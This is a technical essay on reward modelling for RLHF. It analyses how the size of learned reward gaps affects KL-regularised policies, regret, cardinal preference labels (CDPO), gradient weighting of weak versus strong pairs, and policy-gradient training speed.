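Someone who keeps the higher-scored response uses only the sign of the learned gap, but its size also matters to a policy trained with a KL penalty. The exponential formula for the optimal policy comes from fixing a prompt and maximising the expected reward minus the penalty, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

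$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every response, so $\log\pi(y)$ equals $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses this derivation and describes the result as the reference policy tilted exponentially by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this solution is unique and notes that statistical physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

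Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. If the learned reward gap is 2, the optimal policy generates the better response 88% of the time. If the gap is 0.2, that falls to 55%, although the reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases. Only the ratio of the gap to $\beta$ matters, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 would also give 88%.

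In this setting, the expected cost of a pair is its true gap times the probability that the policy writes the worse response:

| Learned gap | Ranked correctly? | Chance of the worse response | Cost if the true gap is 0.5 | Cost if the true gap is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 4.7% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 47.5% | 0.24 | 2.38 |
| −0.1 | No | 52.5% | 0.26 | 2.62 |
| −3 | No | 95.3% | 0.48 | 4.76 |

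Raising the learned gap on a strong pair from −0.1 to 0.1 corrects the ranking but increases the policy's reward by only 0.25 points. Raising it from 0.1 to 3 increases the reward by more than 2 points without changing accuracy.

A learned gap can also be too large. If the goal includes the KL penalty, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best achievable value by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true reward. The shortfall is zero only if the learned gaps equal the true ones. For a pair with a true gap of 0.2, a reward model that ranks it backwards with a gap of −0.2 causes a shortfall of 0.02, while one that ranks it correctly with a gap of 5 causes a shortfall of 0.56. In the second case, the policy earns slightly more true reward than the optimal one (0.20 against 0.11), so the shortfall comes entirely from the penalty for moving too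 far from the reference. How much this matters depends on whether staying near the reference is valuable in itself, for example because it keeps answers varied.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show that Bradley-Terry scores can exaggerate gaps in this way. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The learned gap between the two is 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 1 the policy multiplies the odds of the second over the first by ten, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. They replace the reward with $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer that is good enough. This reduces the factor to 1.01.

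The transformation preserves the order of any two responses to the same prompt, so it can't change accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, but it did change the policies. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using either the original or the transformed rewards. The transformed rewards gave better combinations of win rate and KL divergence on both tasks. For helpfulness, they set $r_{\text{ref}}$ at about the 85th percentile of rewards for the supervised model's answers to each prompt, so that training would concentrate on the poorer answers.

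### When ranking alone is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Its scores can then be any increasing function of the true reward. Such scores might give the wrong preference probabilities but, they say, would not affect the result of optimisation. They mention sampling-based optimisation as a case where this holds. Best-of-n is the clearest example, since the highest-scored of several samples is the best one if the ranking is correct. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. But the argument doesn't carry over to training with a KL penalty, where an increasing transformation of the reward can change the policy, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

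The argument also requires the model to rank every pair correctly, and real reward models misrank many. Sun and colleagues prove that an imperfect model will still mostly agree with the true order if it agrees closely enough with noisy labels, but their theorem assumes more than 85% agreement with those labels. In their numerical examples of annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs, only 67% to 84% of the labels are correct. No model could agree with those labels more often than the true order does, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

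High accuracy still limits lost reward if no gap is very large. In the 100-pair example, a model with 99% accuracy loses at most 0.05 per pair, when its one error is on a strong pair. At 83% accuracy, the loss can range from 0.085 per pair if all 17 errors are on weak pairs to 0.85 if they are all on strong ones. Accuracy is also enough to rank models when all the gaps are equal, because lost reward is then the error rate times the gap.

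### Low average error and high regret

Lost reward depends on the test pairs, and policy training changes which responses occur. The standard measure of the final damage is regret, meaning how much true reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy available. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, adapt definitions by Karwowski and colleagues and by Fluri and colleagues to RLHF. They compare only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy, and divide the shortfall by the difference between the best and worst of these:

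$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward. They found that policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could have quite different regret.

A reward model can have a tiny average error and still cause high regret. Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt all have true rewards close to 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. But one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses is bad, with a true reward of −5, and the reward model scores it at +10. The reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses is then 0.0015, and its accuracy on random pairs of them is about 99.98%. Lost reward is only 0.001 per pair, so that measure doesn't reveal the problem either.

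With $\beta$ at 1, though, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. They then make up 69% of its output, and its average true reward falls to −3.4. In general, bad responses with a small total reference probability $p$ make up more than half of the output once the reward model scores them more than about $\beta\log(1/p)$ above everything else. That threshold is 9.2 here and would be 0.92 with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

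A guarantee therefore requires a bound on the largest error, or another measure that covers every response. If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on all responses, ignoring any constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, the policy's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most $2\varepsilon$. For reinforcement learning in general, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between two reward functions and proves an upper bound on the regret from optimising one when the other is the true reward.

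A distance that bounds regret only from above can be large even when a reward function is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example, in which multiplying a reward by a positive constant can make the numerical distance between the two versions arbitrarily large without changing the ordering of policies. *STARC* (2023) presents distances that bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for two reward functions to order policies similarly.

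RLHF developers can't use these results directly as a test, because computing such a distance requires the true reward, which they don't have for open-ended text. Scale also matters more in RLHF, because multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 10.

### Why ordinary comparisons can't settle trade-offs

Knowing which response is better on every prompt may not be enough to determine which policy is best. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with two models and three prompts. One model fixes a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other has better style on the remaining two, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable overall.

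No algorithm that learns only from ordinal comparisons, which record which response is better but not by how much, can always choose the best policy. Suppose training can produce only two policies, which differ on two prompts. Policy 1 is better on the first prompt and Policy 2 is better on the second. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their datasets are therefore identical, and the algorithm gives both of them the same policy. That policy is wrong for one of them, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

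The proof requires that training can't improve every prompt at once. If it could, the algorithm could choose the preferred response to each prompt, and the sizes of the gaps wouldn't matter. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs, since the policy has to stay near its starting point and the network can't represent every possible policy. When they tracked 100 validation examples in a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases might be training noise, but the policy clearly didn't improve everywhere.

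The theorem also treats each label as a fixed fact about which response is better. If labels vary according to the Bradley-Terry formula, repeated labels for a pair would reveal the gap between its responses, but few datasets have them. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the share of people choosing a response measures how obvious an improvement is, which can differ from how much it matters. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response whether the correction fixed a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the formula assigns both improvements the same gap.

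Random labels don't solve the problem when people differ, either. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that even if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons don't contain enough information to maximise a varied population's average utility. Suppose 80% of users prefer response B by 1 and 20% prefer response A by 10. A's average utility is higher by 1.2, but only 41.5% of labels would favour it. If the minority's gap were 3, B would have the higher average utility, but the share of labels favouring A would fall only to 40.6%.

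Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often ordinary comparisons lead to the wrong policy. It also doesn't cover the preferences over preferences that Chittepu and colleagues propose. If the two developers in the proof were asked which of the two improvements is larger, they would answer differently, and their datasets would no longer be identical.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

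Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists use such willingness-to-pay questions to measure how strongly people want something. Unlike points on a rating scale, the answers have a meaningful unit, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1 if money has a constant value to each annotator, as the paper assumes. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model fitted to accurate answers for every possible pair leads to the best feasible policy.

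The released dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 of these judgements from five annotators, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators gave some values as hypothetical amounts of money and others relative to a reference improvement. They said the extra question made each example take 6–10% longer. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the prompt is about common data structures and the worse response is just "#NAME?". In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explain the term "nuclear family" adequately.

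The evidence for the quality of the labels is mixed. On a small shared set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time, close to the level that Stiennon and colleagues found for ordinary comparisons of news summaries. Sun and colleagues' derivation shows that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes logistic noise in people's judgements of a pair, but assumes nothing about how true gaps are distributed across pairs. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but they seem wrong to count this as evidence against the formula.

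To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace DPO's loss with a squared error, where $w$ is the stated value of the improvement and $\Delta_\theta$ is the learned gap of the implicit reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_\theta - w)^2\big]$$

The method, called cardinal DPO (CDPO), changes both the labels and the shape of the loss, so its advantage over DPO can't all be credited to the labels. A useful control would keep the squared error but give every pair the same $w$.

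Their first experiment tests the theorem most directly. They considered blends of two models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask annotators which model they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, CDPO put more weight on the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83% of the time. So ordinary comparisons were usually good enough, even in a setting designed around trade-offs. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

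In the second experiment, a reward model supplied exact gaps for pairs from UltraFeedback. CDPO trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these gaps, while DPO used only which response in each pair was preferred. CDPO's improvement in true reward over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's, and its policy was better after 2,000 steps than DPO's was after 14,000. The two methods were about equally accurate on pairs with small gaps, but CDPO was more accurate on pairs with large ones. The experiment shows how much knowing preference strength can help, but people can't state gaps this precisely, so human labels would probably help less.

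The third experiment used the human labels in CardinalPrefs. On held-out pairs, CDPO and DPO had almost the same unweighted accuracy, 51.6% and 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by its stated value, which amounts to measuring lost reward, CDPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label each improvement as substance or style. CDPO was slightly more accurate on substance (47.2% against 44.8%), and DPO was more accurate on style (66.7% against 55.6%).

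These differences fit the idea that DPO gives weight to unimportant pairs, but the accuracy figures are erratic. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, CDPO's ordinary accuracy was 65% and DPO's was 50%. With a $\beta$ of 0.25, both fell to 34%, far worse than guessing. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%, but neither figure has error bars.

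## How training divides its effort between weak and strong pairs

The standard reward-model loss treats every label alike, but some pairs change the model more than others. The size of the change depends on how far apart the model already scores the two responses and how similar the network's representations of them are.

The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the learned gap. The derivative of $\sigma(\Delta)$ is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so the derivative of the loss is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which equals $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the model's parameters:

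$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\;\nabla_\phi \Delta$$

The first factor, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. This error factor is 0.50 when the learned gap $\Delta$ is 0, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. On misranked pairs it rises towards 1, reaching 0.88 at a gap of −2. DPO has the same error factor, with the gap taken from the implicit reward.

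Suppose a dataset has 50 strong pairs and 50 near-ties, and every learned gap starts at 0. Each half initially supplies half of the total error factor. Once the strong pairs reach a gap of 4 and the near-ties a gap of 0.2, the near-ties supply 96% of the total. If the model still misranks two of the strong pairs with a gap of −2, each counts about twice as much as a near-tie, but together they supply only 7% of the total because the near-ties outnumber them 25 to 1.

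These shares overstate how much near-ties move the model in any one direction, because their labels often conflict. If $p$ is the probability that a person prefers $y^+$, the expected derivative of the loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. For a pair that splits people 55–45, this is zero at a gap of 0.2. At that gap, individual labels still push it up or down, but the pushes cancel on average. The derivative from a single label has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a 55–45 pair and 0.05 for a 95–5 pair. Near-ties therefore supply most of the updates late in training, but much of what they contribute is noise.

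### The gap that training aims for

Setting the expected derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so the ideal learned gap is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals the true gap under the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the loss recovers the preference probabilities exactly if data is unlimited, the model can represent those probabilities and they fit the formula. When the probabilities don't fit, training converges on the closest set that does. Pukdee et al. warn that the probabilities may not fit if the preferred responses are edited versions of the rejected ones.

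Their analysis also shows how the loss weighs errors when a model can't fit every pair. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often they occur in the data. Predicting 45% for a pair whose true probability is 55% gives a divergence of 0.02. Predicting 5% when the true probability is 95% gives 2.65, about 130 times as much, though each counts as one error when measuring accuracy. With unlimited data, then, the standard loss already penalises mistakes on strong pairs far more heavily than accuracy does. A trade-off between weak and strong pairs must come from something else, such as limited data or noisy labels.

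Training on one label per pair may make the reward gap on weak pairs too wide. In the wedding-dress example from Stiennon and colleagues, four labellers chose one summary and three chose the other. If all seven votes enter the loss, the ideal reward gap for that pair is $\log\frac{4}{3}$, or 0.29. If only the majority's choice enters, the observed probability of that choice is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gap does widen more slowly as it grows. If training could adjust this pair's gap independently of the others, going from 2 to 4 would take about six times as long as going from 0 to 2.

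Whether the gap grows that large depends on how freely the network can fit each pair separately. If it has to give similar pairs similar gaps, conflicting labels on those pairs will keep the gaps small. If it can memorise individual pairs, each gap can grow in the direction of its own label, even if that label is wrong.

There is some evidence that gaps do become too large. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After about 10,000 steps, or two passes through the data, most predicted preference probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on both the training and validation sets. Yet Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowd workers only about 63% of the time, so near-certainty is hard to justify for most of these pairs. Memorised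 labels can't be the whole explanation, because a probability near 0 on a training pair means that the model confidently contradicts the label.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their four baselines for two passes through the data, to match the number of examples their own method gets. The second pass lowered every baseline's accuracy on held-out pairs by two to three points. We would expect this if the later updates mostly fitted noise in the remaining close pairs, though ordinary overfitting to strong pairs could also cause it. Despite the lower accuracy, generation improved for two of the three DPO variants. The win rate over plain DPO rose by about three points for DPO-margin-1 and about six for DPO-margin-gt-scaled, but fell by about five for DPO-margin-gt.

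### Similar responses get smaller updates

The second factor in the gradient, $\nabla_\phi\Delta$, measures how much the learned gap changes when the parameters change. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this factor tends to be small when the network represents the two responses similarly.

A typical reward model turns each response into a vector $h$, its final-layer representation, and computes the score as $w^\top h + b$. The learned gap is therefore $w^\top(h^+ - h^-)$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is just $h^+ - h^-$. For the scoring layer, the size of the update is exactly

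$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert$$

Suppose the model misranks one pair with a gap of −2, and the distance between that pair's two representations is 1. It ranks another pair correctly with a gap of 2, and the distance there is 10. The first pair's update has size 0.88 and the second's has size 1.2, so the pair the model already ranks correctly changes the scoring layer more.

For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derived only an upper bound on the gradients, proportional to the distance between the representations, under a smoothness assumption. An upper bound doesn't show that the gradients grow with distance, so they also measured them. Among pairs with nearly the same error factor, the gradients were larger when the representations were further apart.

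The distance between two responses' representations is different from the strength of the preference between them, so larger updates for distant pairs don't necessarily favour strong preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a correct piece of code and a version with a logical error look almost identical, but the error makes the second one useless, so the preference is strong even though the representations are close. In another, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the preference is strong and the representations are distant. A preference can also be weak when the representations are distant, as with two equally good answers in completely different wording. A label little better than chance then causes a large update. A model trained with the standard loss may therefore learn too little from subtle but decisive mistakes and too much from superficial differences.

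The problem seems to be worst for reasoning. On RewardBench, pairs in the Reasoning category had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. Xie and colleagues tried to correct this with NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between representations divided by the pair's own distance. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. NormBT raised Reasoning accuracy by 3 to 8 points in all four combinations of model and dataset, while the average across categories rose by only 1 to 2 points. Among test pairs ranked correctly only with NormBT or only without it, NormBT's advantage was greatest where the representations were close.

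In this case, the reward model became more accurate on subtle pairs without selecting worse responses. Xie and colleagues used the Gemma models for best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts, with up to 402 samples per prompt, and a larger reference reward model gave higher scores to the responses that NormBT selected. The reference model was trained partly on the dataset the pairs came from, so it may share some of that dataset's quirks. The team did not train a policy on either reward model. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% on hard pairs but fell slightly on easy ones, from 84.6% to 83.8%.

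NormBT multiplies every weight in a batch by a running average of the distance. According to the paper's formulas, removing this average changes the overall size of the updates but not how they are divided among the pairs in a batch. In a control experiment without the average, Reasoning accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 80.7% for the full method and 75.4% for the standard loss. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the scale of the updates over time as well as on correcting for distance. Xie and colleagues did tune the standard loss's learning rate, which makes it less likely that NormBT did better simply because its updates happened to be a better size.

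DPO has no scoring layer, but it should show a similar effect. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so if two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel out of the learned gap. If the two responses differ only in their last line, the whole update comes from that line.

### Training on one strength band at a time

The gradient only measures how much a pair changes the model. Wang and colleagues tested whether the change is useful by training separate reward models on pairs of different strengths.

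Since their data had only one label per pair, they first had to estimate each pair's strength. They trained ten reward models on the same set of about 150,000 comparisons in different random orders, and used the average learned gap across the ten as the estimate. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models on average gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on that label.

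Three of the pairs show the range of gaps. For a question about how to study efficiently for a test, the annotator preferred a response that said only "That's a tough one." to one that offered several sensible strategies, and the average gap was −5.86. For a request for help with a running routine, the two responses were nearly interchangeable, both asking what kind of running or program the user wanted, and the gap was 0.0027. For a request for a singer's home address, the preferred response refused and the rejected one supplied an address, and the gap was 9.16.

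Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal bands, and trained a new reward model on each band alone.

| Position in the ranking | Average learned gap | Validation accuracy after training on the band alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | Below 0 | Worse than guessing |
| 20–40% | Around 0 | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Above 0 | Well above guessing |
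| Top 10% | Highest | Good, but not the best of the ten |

The bottom bands were harmful because many of their labels were wrong, not because the preferences were weak. When the team flipped those labels and retrained, accuracy improved a lot, so the responses must have differed in ways a model could learn from. The true near-ties were mostly in the 20–40% range. A model trained on about 15,000 of them did no better than chance on the full validation set, even though it included many pairs with an obvious winner.

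That result may be partly built into the method. If ten models have trained on a label and their average gap is still close to zero, the label probably doesn't follow any pattern they could learn, so training an eleventh model on such pairs is bound to give disappointing results. However, an independent check with GPT-4 suggests that the ranking reflects something real. GPT-4's labels for the validation pairs matched the original labels 16.4% of the time on the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% on pairs with a strength near zero and 95.6% on the 500 with the highest.

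The near-ties in UltraFeedback may be more informative than these, since iterative sampling's high accuracy suggests that a model can learn to predict them.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, report that training loss fell faster on the strongest tenth of pairs than on any other band, while validation loss rose. They suspect overfitting, and the gradient suggests a possible mechanism. A model may learn a simple cue, such as whether a response begins with a refusal, that separates nearly all of these pairs. Their error factors then shrink towards zero, leaving little gradient for learning subtler differences. The reward gaps keep widening, so when the cue fails on a validation pair, the model scores the wrong response much higher. The team found a similar division into harmful, uninformative and useful bands in a dataset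 of summary comparisons.

Training on one band alone also doesn't show what that band contributes to a mixture. Weak pairs might be useless on their own but still help a model that has already learned the obvious distinctions from strong pairs. A better test would be to remove one band at a time from the full dataset, replace it with an equal number of pairs from the other bands, and measure accuracy on weak and strong pairs separately.

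Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained on the original labels with models trained on corrected or softened ones. The models trained on the original labels scored higher on the original validation set because they had learned to reproduce some of its noise. Most of the difference in accuracy came from validation pairs that were ambiguous or probably mislabelled. But when the team trained policies without a KL penalty, training was steadier with the corrected models, and on harmful prompts GPT-4 clearly preferred the resulting policies' answers. The improvement was smaller on ordinary requests for help. Choosing the reward model by its accuracy on the original labels would therefore have meant choosing a worse one for training, at least in this setting.

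### A bound that favours large margins

Chittepu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer strong pairs, in the form of an upper bound on a reward model's error rate. They assume that the reward is linear, so the learned gap of pair $i$ is $\Delta_i = w^\top\psi_i$, where $\psi_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. They also assume that $w$ has length at most $\Lambda$, that every $\psi_i$ has length at most $R$, and that each training pair comes with a positive margin $m_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training pairs,

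$$P(\text{misranked}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2\!\big(1+e^{m_i-\Delta_i}\big) + 2\Lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{S}}{n} + \varepsilon, \qquad S = \sum_i m_i^{-2}$$

The first term is the training loss with the margins included, up to a constant factor. The last term, $\varepsilon$, depends only on $n$ and $\delta$ and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second term measures how easily the model could fit chance patterns in the training data. To derive it, the proof replaces the yes-or-no count of errors with a penalty that is 1 when the learned gap is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 as the gap reaches $m_i$. The steepness of this slope is $1/m_i$, so when the margin is small, a tiny change in the scores can greatly reduce the penalty on a training pair without improving the model on new pairs. The bound adds up the squared steepness, $1/m_i^2$, over the training pairs.

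This makes the second term very sensitive to small margins. A margin of 0.5 adds 4 to the sum, while a margin of 5 adds 0.04. A single margin of 0.01 adds as much as 250,000 margins of 5. The team's main experiment had fewer than half that many examples.

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that random sampling has a tighter bound and should generalise better. Random sampling should indeed have the smaller sum. In DPO-PoP, the margin for each pair used in training is the learned gap of its weaker partner. Under the idealised sampling described earlier, with partners drawn at random and no one-point rule, the weakest tenth of the preferences supplies 33% of the margins for iterative sampling and 19% for random sampling.

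That conclusion is based only on the second term, but the margins also appear in the first. If a model separates a pair by 3, the pair contributes 0.18 to the first term's average with a margin of 1, but 3.07 with a margin of 5. An upper limit above 1 is useless for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. Larger margins tighten the bound only if the model achieves the larger gaps, so comparing the two samplers would also require their training losses.

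DPO-PoP also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires positive margins drawn together with the pairs, but DPO-PoP computes its margins from the policy during training and clips negative ones to zero. A single margin of zero makes the sum, and therefore the upper bound, infinite. Plain DPO has a margin of zero on every pair, yet it was as accurate as random sampling on UltraFeedback's test pairs, so a smaller upper bound evidently doesn't have to mean a smaller error.

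The largest difficulty is that the bound limits classification error only on new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. Of the team's tests, the UltraFeedback test set comes closest to this, and there iterative sampling was more accurate than random sampling, the opposite of what the bound would suggest. The two samplers' bounds also apply to different kinds of test. Random sampling trains mostly on strong pairs, so its bound applies to error on mostly strong pairs, which are usually easier.

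Chittepu and colleagues reply that the UltraFeedback test set is close to the training data, and that the bound's effect should be stronger on RewardBench and on the policies' own writing, which differ more from the training data. But the theorem has no term for a difference between training and test data, so it doesn't explain why small margins should matter more when the two differ. It also doesn't cover what a policy will write. They acknowledge that real reward models aren't linear and describe the bound as intuition rather than a guarantee. The intuition that a model has more freedom to fit noise on small-margin pairs is reasonable, but it needs support beyond this theorem.

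### Strong pairs have to be relevant

Pukdee and colleagues address the shift directly, in a bound where the training and test pairs can come from different sources. They start from a simple fact. If the error in a learned gap is smaller than the true gap, the model ranks the pair correctly. A model can therefore tolerate larger errors on strong pairs than on weak ones. For any threshold $k$, their bound has the form

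$$\text{accuracy} \ge P\big(|\text{true gap}| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

Here $C$ depends on the model's flexibility and the amount of data, and the probability is over test pairs. For any two reward functions the model could learn, we can divide how much they disagree on the training comparisons by how much they disagree on the test responses. The smallest such ratio over all pairs of functions is $\lambda$, called connectivity.

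If connectivity is low, two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on the training data and still disagree about the test responses, so we can't tell from the training data which one is right. For example, a dataset might compare only polite answers with rude ones. Even if all the preferences were strong, a model could get every one right without learning anything about whether code works.

Pukdee and colleagues first tested this with 16 artificial items whose true rewards they knew. They compared learning from the original rewards with learning from rewards that kept the same ranking but were evenly spaced, so that no two were very close. Even spacing gave higher accuracy, particularly with few training comparisons and on the pairs whose original rewards were closest.

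A second test varied which items appeared as the rejected response. Connectivity was low both when these were nearly always the worst items and when they were nearly always among the best. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected items to increase connectivity helped only if the true gaps were already large enough to learn.

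They then trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
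| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP (preferences among Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained on SHP had the smallest gaps but beat both models trained on the safety-heavy datasets, whose comparisons were less relevant to the test. UltraFeedback had less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, and the model trained on it was the most accurate. This fits the theory that connectivity and gap size both matter, but four datasets can't establish it, and UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the source of the test prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet the model trained on it was no less accurate. The theorem is also about true gaps, while the table shows learned gaps, which might be too large for the reasons given above.

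The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that better-connected data leads to better writing. But the same calculation could help explain Chittepu and colleagues' results if the test responses came from the policies themselves. Random sampling might do well because its strong pairs cover the distinctions that matter in those responses. But random sampling could do badly on another dataset if some kinds of response appeared only in weak pairs and the policy rarely trained on them.

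## How policy training responds to the size of reward gaps

When a reward model is learning from labels, a near-tie between two responses can change it more than a clear win that it already ranks correctly. By contrast, policy training with a separate reward model bases its updates on the scores themselves, so two responses with nearly equal scores produce almost no update, even if the scores are in the right order.

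Developers usually train the policy by policy gradient, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score. The simplest case is a tabular policy, in which every response $y$ to a prompt has its own parameter $\theta_y$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. If $V$ is the average reward of the policy's responses, then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

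Training makes a response more likely if it scores above average, and the further above average it scores, the stronger the effect. If all the likely responses have about the same score, every derivative of the objective is close to zero. A response with a very high score doesn't help much if the policy almost never generates it, because the derivative for that response is also proportional to its probability, $\pi(y)$.

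Reward variance measures this spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)^2\big]$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared reward gap between two responses sampled independently from the policy, so unlike accuracy, it depends on the size of the learned gaps. For a tabular policy, the length of the policy gradient is at most the square root of the reward variance.

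Suppose a policy writes each of two responses half the time. If a reward model scores them 1 and −1, the derivative of expected reward with respect to the better response's logit is 0.5. If another reward model scores them 0.01 and −0.01, the derivative is 0.005. Both models rank the pair correctly, but without a KL penalty, training with the second takes a hundred times as long to reach the same probabilities.

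The exponential formula for the optimal policy describes only the policy that training would end with. Dividing both the reward scores and $\beta$ by 100 would leave that policy unchanged, but plain gradient ascent would take a hundred times as long to reach it.

### What the theorems establish

Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary language models, which write responses token by token. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time before the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy at the start. Then

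$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

If the average reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to a rise in any reward, including the true one, however accurate the reward model is. The proof shows that low variance keeps both the initial gradient and the gradient's rate of change small. The second result is needed because a gradient that starts small could grow quickly once training began.

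The bound doesn't guarantee fast training when variance is high. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length $L$ and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. It is proportional to $1/L^2$, which is less than four in a million when $L$ is 512 tokens. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect slow training when variance is low, but a developer couldn't use it to predict the number of steps.

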